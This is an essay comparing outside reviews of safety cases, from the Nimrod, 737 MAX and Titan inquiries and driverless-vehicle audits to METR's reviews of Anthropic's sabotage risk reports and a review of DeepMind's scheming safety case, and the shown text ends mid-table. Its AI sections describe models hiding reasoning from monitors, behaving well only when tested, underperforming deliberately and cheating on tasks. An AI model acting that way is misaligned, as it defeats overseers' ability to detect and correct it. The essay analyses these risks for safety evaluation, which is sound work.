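Outside specialists saw the danger in *Titan*, a submersible that took passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. It was not autonomous, but its carbon-fibre hull was new technology for carrying people to that depth. In 2018, specialists in crewed submersibles drew up a letter to the chief executive of OceanGate, which built *Titan*. They warned that the company's experimental approach could end in catastrophe and urged him to have an outside body certify the vessel. OceanGate went ahead without certification. In June 2023 the submersible imploded, killing the chief executive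 and four other people. US Coast Guard investigators concluded in 2025 that the deaths had been preventable.

The specialists' letter of objection to OceanGate had no legal force. A company that needs a certificate to operate must answer such an objection or wait, but OceanGate didn't need one and could simply disagree. The specialists may well deserve credit for an accurate forecast, but the accident alone does not show how reliable such warnings are, because experts also warn about some unusual designs that never fail, and inquiries don't examine those warnings.

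### The cases side by side

The table compares the three groups of reviewers on five conditions that a review might need in order to prevent an accident.

| Condition | Nimrod: QinetiQ | 737 MAX: the FAA | *Titan*: outside specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Failed to read the manufacturer's reports | Saw fragmented documents that were partly out of date | Limited, as outsiders |
| Independence | A separate company | Delegated much of the work to Boeing employees | Outside the company |
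| Competence | Sent a poorly briefed representative | Some engineers had little experience of key aspects | Experienced with submersibles |
| Time | Involved in a project that lasted about four years | Nearly five years, but possibly too few specialists | Warned five years before the accident |
| Authority to halt | Could refuse its agreement | Could refuse the certificate | None |

The FAA had the most power of the three. It grounded the MAX in the United States three days after the second crash, but before the first crash its staff did not know enough about MCAS to have a reason to refuse the certificate. QinetiQ could have withheld its agreement, which would probably have delayed the safety case, but it had no reason to because it had not looked for one. The *Titan* specialists had a reason to object but no power to act on it. It seems that a review can fail if any one of these conditions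 is missing, even if the others are strong.

Time is the hardest condition to assess from the outside. QinetiQ was involved long enough for somebody to read the reports, but the organisation it advised was under great strain. In The Nimrod Review, the full report on XV230, Haddon-Cave describes how the ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its output costs by 20% in five years, a pressure he thinks distracted people from safety. Managers under such pressure have little reason to welcome an adviser who finds that 40% of the hazards are still open.

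The reviews in these cases could have failed without any dishonesty, although Haddon-Cave accused BAE of deliberately withholding information. The Gujarat trial showed that auditors' incentives can corrupt their findings. These inquiries found more ordinary causes of failure, such as an unread report, an outdated document and a rule that excluded the wrong component from review.

A client could check for some of these failures before relying on a favourable opinion. The local authority deciding on the shuttle could ask its assessor which reports she has read, how many hazards are still open, and which version of the software the documents describe. The ministry could have asked QinetiQ the first two questions in a few minutes. The third would have helped with the MAX, but an FAA official would still have had to find someone who could describe all the changes to MCAS.

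### Why inquiries cannot give a failure rate

Accident inquiries examine only flaws that led to accidents, so they alone cannot show how often reviewers catch flaws. Suppose that 100 safety cases each contain a dangerous flaw, and that one in five of the flaws that reviewers miss eventually causes an accident. If reviewers catch 90 of the flaws, there will be two accidents. If they catch only ten, there will be 18. In both situations, every inquiry will find that a review missed something. The number of accidents differs, but one could learn nothing from it without knowing how many safety cases were flawed before review.

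Accident inquiries leave out the cases that did not end in an accident. Hart notes in his letter that in the five years before the review, the world's airlines averaged only one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and US airlines had lost one passenger in more than ten years. Delegation was already established practice. Review therefore cannot have been failing in most certification projects in ways that caused crashes, but this record does not show that review deserves the credit, because safety also depends on pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers.

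Hindsight is another difficulty. Anyone who knows how XV230 burned will pick H73 out of the list immediately, but in 2004 it was one of many open hazards, and a reviewer with a limited budget would have had to decide which to pursue. It is also obvious now that somebody should have asked what a faulty sensor would do to MCAS. But the 737 has many other unchanged parts that affect new ones, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that certification already involved so many small details that people might lose sight of the whole aircraft. Requiring reviewers to examine everything that could affect a change might help them find the next dangerous interaction, or the extra detail might make it harder to notice.

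Hindsight affects some findings much more than others. Investigators can establish from documents and interviews whether QinetiQ read the reports and whether the FAA's staff understood MCAS, and the answers would be the same if neither aircraft had crashed. Claims about what a better review would have prevented are less secure. The review team was careful about such claims, and Hart raised the effect of poor communication on MCAS as a question to consider. The team's task was to examine the certification process, which is narrower than establishing why the aircraft crashed.

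One well-documented case can also refute a general claim. The Nimrod's safety case was unsound even though an independent organisation had agreed to it, so a developer cannot treat such agreement as proof that its own safety case is sound. Showing that independent agreement is usually worthless would take far more than one case, and these inquiries do not show it.

### What the inquiries recommended

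Supporters of expert review can reply that the people who investigated these failures did not reject it, and several asked for more independent scrutiny. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), a speech to the oil and gas industry, lists independence among four main principles and applies it to the setting of safety policy, regulation, auditing and enforcement. Haddon-Cave also recommended an independent authority for military airworthiness. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including that one, according to his public statement (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *Nimrod Review*).

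Individual members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, who did not have to agree with one another, made similar recommendations. They wanted the FAA to have enough experienced engineers to make important decisions itself, and to become involved early enough to know about every design assumption and change. They wanted Boeing employees who act for the FAA to be able to talk to FAA engineers without fear of punishment. They also suggested that manufacturers should have a safety group that is independent of the designers and has real influence over the design.

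The reply is a good argument against abolishing review, but it is weaker evidence that these reviews failed for lack of independence. QinetiQ was already independent of BAE, and a second adviser who read as little would have changed nothing. The FAA did need more distance from Boeing in some respects, since there were signs of undue pressure, but the best-supported findings are that it lacked information and had too few specialists. A more independent regulator with the same documents and staff would probably also have missed the problems with MCAS.

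Haddon-Cave also found that outside consultants generally wrote military safety cases, and that some of them had never seen the aircraft. The consultants tended to try to prove an aircraft safe when they should have been asking what might make it unsafe. He recommended that the armed services write the cases themselves, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment, and call them "risk cases" to discourage writers from presuming the equipment safe. This is consistent with his principle of independence, because writing a case and checking it are different jobs. However, an organisation that followed his advice could end up with fewer outsiders working on its safety case.

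His criticisms of audits matter more for review. He found that auditors of military safety cases tended to check whether people had followed the process, not whether the argument was any good. A former railway inspector had told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Cullen's findings began to appear in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod's safety case started.

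The Cullen and Haddon-Cave inquiries reached the same conclusion in different industries, but they are not fully independent pieces of evidence. Haddon-Cave acknowledges a huge debt to Cullen's work, and he drew on the views of Kelly and McDermid, whose ideas on safety arguments appear throughout this field. An investigator who has read earlier reports will know what to look for, and may be more likely to find it. The inquiries' agreement is still some evidence, because the failures occurred separately and each inquiry had its own witnesses.

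Inquiries also rarely test their own remedies. Their recommendations are the informed opinions of people who examined one disaster. Nobody can rerun the Nimrod programme with a better adviser to see whether XV230 would have survived. Researchers could easily study some of the recommendations in other ways. For example, they could give two groups of reviewers the same flawed argument, titled "safety case" for one group and "risk case" for the other, and count the objections each group raises.

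The reforms that followed the Nimrod report may not suit autonomous systems well. Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, examined the structure British defence set up afterwards, in which named senior people are responsible for accepting risks to life. Some organisations check that equipment is safe to operate, and others check that its operators are properly trained. An autonomous vessel takes over some of the operator's decisions, so it falls partly under both. Those who train sailors cannot judge a machine's training data, and equipment certifiers cannot assess its decisions with their usual software methods.

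Spayne and colleagues propose a third kind of approval, that a system is "safe to operate itself safely". They were still testing the idea in interviews when they wrote. In their earlier interviews with 20 people from the defence ministry and industry, most confused automated systems, which follow predefined rules, with autonomous ones. Even if all of them were fully independent of a developer, they might still not know what to ask it.

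## Outside review of driverless-vehicle safety cases

Developers of driverless vehicles publish a good deal about their methods and crash records but very little about what outside reviewers thought of their safety cases. Much of the public material comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo has described how it checks its own safety case and has announced audits by an outside company. A journal has also reviewed a comparison of Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers.

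### How Waymo checks its own safety case

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that Waymo calls the Case Credibility Assessment. The main claim of Waymo's safety case is that its service poses no unreasonable risk. To support this claim, the company sets acceptance criteria, which are results the driving system must achieve. In June 2025, Waymo announced a paper describing the twelve criteria it uses before deployment (Waymo, 2025).

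The assessment covers the argument, the evidence and the way the company puts both into practice. The shuttle examples below are invented.

| Part | What the reviewers judge | A question about the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | Whether each criterion is reasonable, and whether the criteria together support the main claim without fallacies | Is it enough for the shuttle to brake as promptly as an attentive bus driver? |
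| Evidence | Whether the methods are rigorous, staff apply them consistently and the analysis is broad enough | Did the braking tests include rain and darkness? |
| Implementation | Whether the company follows its own procedures and keeps the safety case up to date | Did the engineers repeat the tests after the last software update? |

Favarò and colleagues express these judgements in words, without a numerical scale. One of their examples is Waymo's collision-avoidance testing, which compares the driving system with a computer model of a human driver. To pass, the system must perform at least as well as the model in each group of scenarios. The safety case must also support the claims that this criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the system meets it.

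The tests cover only conflicts that another road user starts, and they provide weaker evidence about the most severe crashes. Waymo plots such gaps on a chart of the situations its methods need to cover, so that other methods can fill them. Authors also have to state each argument's limitations and record, in a separate column, the alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. If the system misses a target, the company delays approval and decides how urgently its engineers should act.

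Waymo's own staff write and review its safety case. The writers are independent of the people who developed the testing methods, so they can more easily notice defeaters. The owners of each method then check that the safety case describes it correctly, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. Kelly values this kind of internal review, but these staff are judging their own company's product, and no outsider can see which objections they raised.

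*Assessing a Safety Case* (2026) describes a more recent method that includes scoring. The method distinguishes whether a company has specified a procedure from whether it has applied it, and separately assesses the status of the evidence. If the shuttle company had an excellent written procedure for brake tests but no record that anyone had carried them out, a single verdict on the brakes could hide that difference.

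Favarò and colleagues warn against inferring the quality of a driving system from the quality of the argument for it. They call their work a methods paper, not a results paper, so readers can judge whether Waymo asks sensible questions but not whether its answers are good.

### What Waymo's auditors examined

The outside company was TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification firm. Its first review, which Waymo (2024) announced in December 2024, covered Waymo's programme for working with police, firefighters and other emergency responders. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024), TÜV SÜD took part in closed-course tests, including tests of whether the vehicle could recognise an officer's instructions and deal with an active accident scene. The reviewers therefore observed the vehicle's behaviour, but only in a small part of its work.

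In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced two more audits, which had taken several months. One covered remote assistance, in which a vehicle requests information from a human agent about a confusing situation. TÜV SÜD examined training and working practices, visited the site for several days, and confirmed that the programme followed the best practice of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group.

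The other audit covered the safety case programme. The auditors read Waymo's policies on how to write claims, identify evidence and manage the process. They also checked, through staff interviews and other means, that people followed the policies consistently. They concluded that the programme met AVSC's guidance on assessing safety cases and ISO 15026-2, an international standard on the structure and contents of assurance cases.

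Waymo's announcement includes no audit report, list of findings, or verdict on whether the claims in the safety case are true, the acceptance criteria are strict enough, or the remaining risk is acceptable. A company could have excellent procedures for managing claims and still be wrong about how its vehicles respond to a child running into the road. Haddon-Cave criticised military auditors for checking the process and neglecting the argument, and readers of the announcement cannot tell how far TÜV SÜD went beyond checking the process.

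The audit should stay relevant for longer than a review of a particular vehicle, because it gives evidence that staff follow Waymo's procedures, and Waymo will presumably use the same procedures for its next software release. The audit is probably moderate evidence that Waymo manages its safety case well and weak evidence that the case is right.

Developers may also have helped shape the standards that auditors use. When the emergency-responder review came out, Favarò, who heads Waymo's work on safety best practices, said that the company had spent years informing industry best practices. The most experienced companies often help write engineering standards, and a new industry has few other people to ask. But a standard shaped by developers may omit questions that no developer has thought of or wants to answer.

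### Aurora and the assessor it hired

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, commissioned a deeper audit of its safety case. In the first quarter of 2026, it hired Edge Case, the consultancy where Wagner and Carlan developed their safety case framework. Over three months, Edge Case reviewed the structure of the entire safety case and examined a sample of claims that it chose itself. It compared them with federal guidance and standards including UL 4600 and ISO 26262. According to Truck News' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora’s autonomous trucking safety case*, the companies called this one of the first comprehensive independent evaluations of an entire safety case.

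Edge Case found Aurora's safety case "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained". In Kelly's procedure, this verdict covers the argument's form and its agreement with accepted practice. Edge Case also said that hard facts support Aurora's safety claims, which is closer to an audit of the evidence. It did not publish any defeaters its reviewers raised or Aurora's answers, so outsiders cannot judge how hard the reviewers tried to defeat the argument.

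Sampling is a reasonable way to audit a large safety case, but it can easily miss a small number of serious flaws. Suppose a case has 1,000 claims, five of them badly wrong. A reviewer who examines 60 claims at random has a 73% chance of picking none of the five. A good reviewer would improve on this by choosing the claims that matter most or look doubtful. Edge Case chose its sample independently, which prevented Aurora from steering it towards the best evidence, but the announcement doesn't give the sample's size or the basis for choosing it.

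Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, sits on Edge Case's board of directors. Edge Case disclosed this and said that he has no role in selecting projects or in reviewing or influencing the content of reports. But the executives who manage the assessors answer to a board that includes the head of the company under review, which weakens the assessors' independence. Nobody has shown that the connection affected the audit, but Edge Case could have an interest in pleasing Aurora even if Urmson never mentioned the project.

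### What journal referees could check

Journal peer review differs from these audits in who chooses the reviewers and what readers can see afterwards. A journal's editor normally selects the referees, whereas Aurora selected its own assessor. The journal then publishes the paper, so readers who distrust the referees can check it for mistakes themselves.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's taxis drove without a human driver through January 2025. The data on Waymo's crashes come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. The human benchmark combines police-reported crashes with state data on the distance people drive, and is limited to similar vehicles on similar roads in the places where Waymo operated.

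Waymo's vehicles had significantly fewer crashes that caused any reported injury, fewer that set off an airbag and fewer with a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections.

| Intersection crashes between vehicles | Reduction | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment | 91% | 76% to 98% |

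Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists also fell significantly, as did single-vehicle and secondary crashes with injuries. Kusano and colleagues found no significant increase in any of their 11 groups of crashes. That finding is weaker for the rarer groups because a real increase could go unnoticed with few crashes to count.

Referees could check whether the human drivers were a fair comparison, the statistical tests suited the data, and the conclusions followed. Waymo supplied the mileage through a public website, so the referees had to take it largely on trust. Kusano also co-wrote Waymo's safety-case paper, so the study is not an outsider's assessment of the company.

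An error in the mileage would have to be very large to change the main conclusion. If Waymo had driven only half the miles it reported, its true crash rate would be twice the reported rate, and the 96% reduction in injury crashes at intersections would become 92%. The result would be the same if it had reported only half of those crashes. Such errors matter more when the reduction is smaller. A true reduction of 40% would look like 70% if the company reported twice the miles it drove.

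*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study by other researchers, needs no mileage data because it compares the mix of crash types among driverless vehicles with the mix among human drivers. Suppose that 30 of every 100 human crashes happen at intersections. If a driverless fleet covering the same distance has 96% fewer of those and 70% fewer of the rest, intersections will account for only about 5% of its crashes. Researchers could see this change without knowing how far the fleet had driven. The results agree in direction with those of Kusano and colleagues, but a study of the mix cannot measure the overall crash rate, since a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

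Insurance claims provide another check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers generally. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to recent models with modern driver-assistance features, which suggests that the newness of Waymo's cars explains little of the difference.

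The studies use different kinds of data, so one faulty database is unlikely to have produced the whole result. They are still not fully independent, because they all cover much the same fleet over overlapping periods.

Since the journal study, Waymo's total distance driven without a human driver has grown, reaching 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025 and passing 200 million in February 2026. On its public dashboard, which counts crashes regardless of fault, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than the human benchmark through December 2025, a difference of 35 crashes. An undated Waymo edition with higher counts reports a 95% reduction, or 55 fewer crashes.

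Those figures imply that the fleet had about three such crashes in each edition, while the benchmark predicted about 38 in the first and 58 in the second. Because three is so few, the fleet's long-run average over the same distance could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. The second edition's reduction could therefore plausibly be between 85% and 99%, even if the benchmark is exactly right. The fleet still looks much safer than human drivers by this measure. Deaths alone are rarer, and a claim about them would need about five times as many miles as the 56.7 million driven.

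### The next software release

All of this evidence concerns past driving, but a passenger is more interested in the software that will be used next. Favarò and colleagues describe Waymo's readiness review as a prediction. Before each deployment, the company combines simulations and tests of the new release with road data from earlier ones, and safety professionals assess the combined results. The crash study's referees did not have access to that assessment and had no reason to ask for it.

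A good record on past releases makes it more likely that the next one is safe, because the same company is using much the same methods. But it leaves considerable room for a rare mistake. If one release in 50 introduced a serious new fault, a company would still have a 67% chance of getting through 20 releases without one, and the crash record of those 20 could be excellent.

An outside reviewer could help by examining what has changed. For the shuttle, she might ask which parts of the driving software the engineers rewrote, which old tests no longer apply, and what would make them withdraw the update. Wagner and Carlan recommend that developers update, review and publish their safety cases after each change that affects safety. An outside review that takes three months, as Aurora's did, can keep up with frequent releases only if it concentrates on the changes.

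### Whether to publish the safety case

In 2023 Waymo published its safety case framework but not the safety case itself. Julia Ilina, a Waymo spokesperson, told The Verge that developers typically share safety cases with regulators because the documents often contain "sensitive and business-critical information". A detailed safety case could show competitors how a company's sensors and software work, how it tests them, and where they still perform badly.

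Confidentiality may also encourage candour. Waymo's template has a column for authors to list the limitations of their own arguments. An engineer who expects a competitor or an injured passenger's lawyer to read that column may write less in it, which would leave the internal reviewers with less information. For the same reason, a developer might give an outside assessor fewer documents if the assessor intended to publish everything she found.

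Confidentiality may encourage candour, but it does not guarantee it. BAE concealed the number of open hazards from its customer and its independent adviser, although few people outside the Nimrod project would have seen the safety case. Confidentiality mainly protects the developer if the developer is willing to mislead its own reviewer.

Ilina's reply also relies on regulators reading the safety cases, but under self-certification American manufacturers need no federal approval before launch. Tesla began offering paid rides in its driverless Cybercab in Austin in September 2026. Only hours after the launch event, according to International Business Times' *NHTSA Opens Safety Audit Of Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi*, NHTSA opened an audit of how the company had determined that about 1,000 of the vehicles complied with federal rules. In 2021, Waymo itself proposed to regulators that manufacturers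 should begin by certifying their own safety cases. Under such a system, a confidential review might be the only outside scrutiny before the vehicle carries passengers, and the public would have to trust the reviewer without seeing her work.

The main argument for publication is that other people can then judge the reviewer. They may know about a hazard that neither she nor the developer has considered, and they can see whether she asked difficult questions. Wagner and Carlan published the top nine levels of their template argument because they believe safety should be a condition for deploying autonomous vehicles, not a competitive advantage. Favarò and colleagues hope that publishing their methods will counter the belief that only favourable information gets into a safety case. A published method can only partly counter that belief, since a company could follow it and still announce only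 the favourable results.

Publishing a score is less useful than it appears. PlusAI, which plans to launch driverless trucks in 2027, reported a "Safety Case Readiness" of 93.4% for the first half of 2026, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. A reader cannot tell from this whether the missing 6.6% represents a few unfinished documents or the evidence that the truck can stop in time. The score also comes from the company itself, and Graydon and Holloway showed how much a safety case's score can depend on how someone divides up the hazards.

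### What an outsider would need to know

Much of the information that determines a review's weight as evidence contains no trade secrets. The table shows how much of this information appeared in the announcements of the Waymo and Aurora audits.

| Information | Waymo's safety case programme | Aurora's safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | TÜV SÜD | Edge Case |
| Time taken | Several months for two audits | Three months |
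| Material examined | Policies and how staff apply them | Structure of the whole case and a sample of claims |
| Standards | Named | Some named |
| Size of the sample | Not given | Not given |
| Ties between reviewer and developer | None mentioned | Shared board member disclosed |
| Software version | Not given | Not given |
| Objections and replies | Not given | Not given |
| Other reviews of the same case, including unfavourable ones | Not given | Not given |

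The last row matters because a developer may have commissioned several reviews and announced only the best one, as the shuttle company did with its three private assessors. A developer could remove that doubt by announcing each review when it begins and publishing the verdict, whatever it is.

For the shuttle, a useful statement from the assessor would fit on one page. She might report that she examined 120 of the 900 claims in the safety case for one named version of the software, including every claim about pedestrians, and that she raised 14 objections. She might add that the company changed the software in response to two, answered nine with new evidence and persuaded her to withdraw one, and that two remain open. She would describe the open objections in enough detail for readers to understand the danger, without revealing the source code or sensor design. She would also state who chose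 her, who paid her, and whether she hopes to work for the company again.

The 14 objections might reflect a weak safety case or a demanding assessor. The assessor's record on other cases would help readers tell which, and her results on safety cases with planted flaws would help even more. Publishing only the number of objections could also lead developers to prefer assessors who raise few. Descriptions of the objections and the developer's replies are harder to manipulate, because an engineer at another company can judge whether the objections were serious and the replies good enough.

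## Outside review of safety arguments for frontier AI

Reviewers of frontier AI have been more open than the companies behind driverless taxis and trucks, which have announced favourable audits without publishing the auditors' objections. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, has reviewed several risk reports by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and published long lists of objections. In April 2026, a separate team published its review of a safety case by Google DeepMind.

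### Three ratings for each claim

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 carried a very low risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, such as hiding weaknesses in code to help its successors or deliberately doing poor work on safety research. Anthropic considered nine such pathways to catastrophe. It also claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable across conversations.

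METR rated each main claim in three ways. The rating for information depended on whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly and whether it could easily have supplied more. The rating for reasoning depended on whether the evidence and analysis supported the claim and whether Anthropic was realistic about their strength. The third rating was for whether METR agreed with the claim, taking into account evidence from other sources as well.

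METR can therefore agree with a claim and still rate the reasoning for it poorly. Similarly, someone who has ridden the driverless shuttle every day for months might believe its brakes work well but think the company's report on them proves very little.

### From 23 objections to 12

An earlier version of METR's October 2025 review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new, so at least a dozen of the original 23 no longer appear. Anthropic had revised its report after reading METR's comments and had answered other points in writing or in conversation.

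This exchange improved Anthropic's account of Opus 4 but did not make the model safer. A count of objections doesn't show whether the developer resolved them by finding new evidence, narrowing a claim or persuading the reviewer that she was wrong. METR's next review made this easier to judge by including the full text of the objections it had removed.

A question from METR led Anthropic to reexamine how it had trained Opus 4. The model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and people or other programs can monitor this text for signs of bad intentions. This monitoring is less reliable if training has taught the model to leave such signs out. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the written reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might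 not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR's main remaining disagreement concerned the same subject. Anthropic thought Opus 4 would struggle to conceal a deceptive motive, because it would have to plan the concealment without any written reasoning. METR replied that a model might leave bad goals out of the text without planning to, either naturally or because of its training. METR still considered this unlikely for Opus 4, partly because the model's abilities were so limited.

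Anthropic had cited the model's vulnerability to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material the model reads, as a sign that the model was unreliable at complex tasks. METR considered the two largely unrelated. This was a minor issue, similar to the irrelevant premises that Greenwell and colleagues found in older safety cases.

### A model already in use

Anthropic released a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, in early 2026 and wrote a new sabotage report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. (A model is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developer did not intend.) However, METR was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four key claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

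One reason was that many of the tests put the model in artificial situations. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, and Anthropic had not examined in depth how often this happened. METR also listed misbehaviour that it or others had seen. While measuring the models' abilities, it found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did, although it had not checked both models in the same way. Cheating on a programming task is very different from secretly planning to cause a catastrophe, but METR thought that other misbehaviour might have gone unnoticed.

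METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of its abilities. How much evidence those weeks provide depends on how a dangerous model would have behaved. If it would have caused a noticeable incident half of the time, and a safe model never would, the quiet weeks have a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of safety, nearly as high as that of a pass from the shuttle's assessor. If a dangerous model would have waited for a better opportunity 95% of the time, the ratio is only 1.05. Quiet weeks are therefore least informative about the question that most worried METR, whether Opus 4.6 could hide its goals.

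They also came too late to help with the decision to release the model. If Anthropic had needed METR's approval to release it, METR would have had to decide without them.

### Right conclusion, inadequate argument

In May 2026, METR published a review of a different part of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any of its less capable models, automating research and development was very low. It argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, which it treated as an early indicator for other fields.

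Opus 4.6 did too well on most of Anthropic's existing tests for them to show the limits of its abilities, so Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey. It asked 16 employees whether, with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

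Five of the 16 had given higher answers at first. Three thought it likely that the model could become such a replacement, and two thought it already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five to clarify their answers. METR had no particular reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but it warned that following up only the worrying answers could bias the result.

In March, METR wrote that all five changed their answers after the follow-up. By the later review, it had learned from Anthropic that one of them had never directly answered the question. The mistake may have come to light only then because the survey was the main subject of the second review but a small part of the first. The mistake is small, but it shows that competent reviewers can miss an error that a later review finds.

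METR also found a gap in the reasoning. Ruling out full automation would not rule out the danger of enormously faster progress, which could still occur if people chose the direction of the research and AI systems did all the rest.

METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was "inadequate to establish" that the risk was very low, and that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on that evidence alone. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do such research, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports that it could.

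The table shows some of METR's ratings from the three reviews. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not change METR's view of the overall conclusion.

| Review | Claim | Reasoning | Information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 cannot reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Significant issue | Sufficient | Mostly |
| October 2025 | Opus 4 contributes very little to catastrophic risk | Significant issue | Significant issue | Yes |
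| March 2026 | Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the tests | Significant issue | Sufficient | Uncertain |
| March 2026 | The risk from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions is very low but not negligible | Significant issue | Sufficient | Yes |
| May 2026 | Ruling out full automation is enough to call the risk low | Significant issue | Not rated | Uncertain |
| May 2026 | The risk from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Significant issue | Sufficient | Yes |

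METR agreed with all three overall conclusions, as the last column shows, but found a significant issue with the reasoning for each. Reporting only that METR agreed with Anthropic would be accurate but would mislead readers about the arguments, especially in May. METR's agreement that month was a second opinion on the model from people who had their own evidence. That may be more valuable to the public than a check of Anthropic's survey, but it does not strengthen the survey.

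The difference matters most for the next model, because an argument that METR had validated could be reused with new test results. METR's own reasons for trusting Opus 4.6 applied only to that model, and some depended on months of public use that a new model would not have had.

METR's rating scale makes the difference harder to see. METR calls an issue critical only if the issue makes it significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion. It accepted the conclusion in May for other reasons, so it recorded no critical issues in an argument it considered inadequate. It explains that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would probably have called some issues critical if the answers had not been good enough. A fourth rating, for whether the argument establishes its conclusion without outside evidence, would save readers from having to find that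 explanation.

### DeepMind's case on scheming

METR and Anthropic exchanged questions and drafts for weeks. Six people reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case over about four person-months, but they had little contact with the company. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and was able to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers otherwise worked from published documents.

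DeepMind's safety case covers scheming, the covert pursuit of a model's own goals, by its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argues that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had situational awareness, which is roughly an understanding of what it is and where it is running. It then uses tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

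If severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, a developer has to rule out only one. Someone who is 90% confident that the model lacks stealth and, for independent reasons, 90% confident that it lacks situational awareness can be 99% confident that it lacks at least one. But if they are only 60% confident that severe harm requires both, the argument justifies no more than about 59% confidence that the model cannot cause such harm. The team therefore had good reason to examine closely the premise that both are required.

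DeepMind supported the safety argument partly by claiming that people under ordinary supervision at work cannot cause severe harm. The team looked for counter-examples and gave two. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after installing faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Neither loss required exceptional stealth, because in each case a single bad change got past the usual controls.

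DeepMind had not defined severe harm in the safety case, so the team set its own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Knight Capital's loss falls below that threshold, but the harm from CrowdStrike's update is well above it, and one counter-example is enough to refute a general claim. Both incidents were accidents, however, and DeepMind was concerned with deliberate harm. A scheming model might manage one disastrous change that looked like an honest mistake, but a plan that took months would probably still require stealth. DeepMind would therefore need to support a narrower premise.

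The team also graded the test results on a five-point scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. For both abilities, the team found moderate confirmation that the model did badly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak confirmation that it lacked the ability in real use. The shuttle company's evidence would be weaker in a similar way if the company tested the brakes on a dry track and then made a claim about icy hills.

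Two members of the team tried the confirmation measures that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. They found it useful to have to consider the evidence from different angles, but the results were "not directly useful". The team published no numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. Robin Bloomfield, who helped to promote the method, was one of the reviewers, which makes this lukewarm verdict fairly credible. The team's praise for the wider Assurance 2.0 framework deserves more caution because he also helped to develop the framework, and nobody reviewed the same case without it for comparison.

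From its objections the team built three counter-cases, each of which challenges a part of the argument that the conclusion depends on.

| Counter-case | Main objection | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| The tests | The model may have deliberately underperformed, and the situational-awareness tests are narrow | Would apply to most arguments that rest only on a model's behaviour |
| Human oversight | DeepMind does not specify the oversight, and AI systems can act faster and on a larger scale than employees | Could be answered with a detailed description of the oversight |
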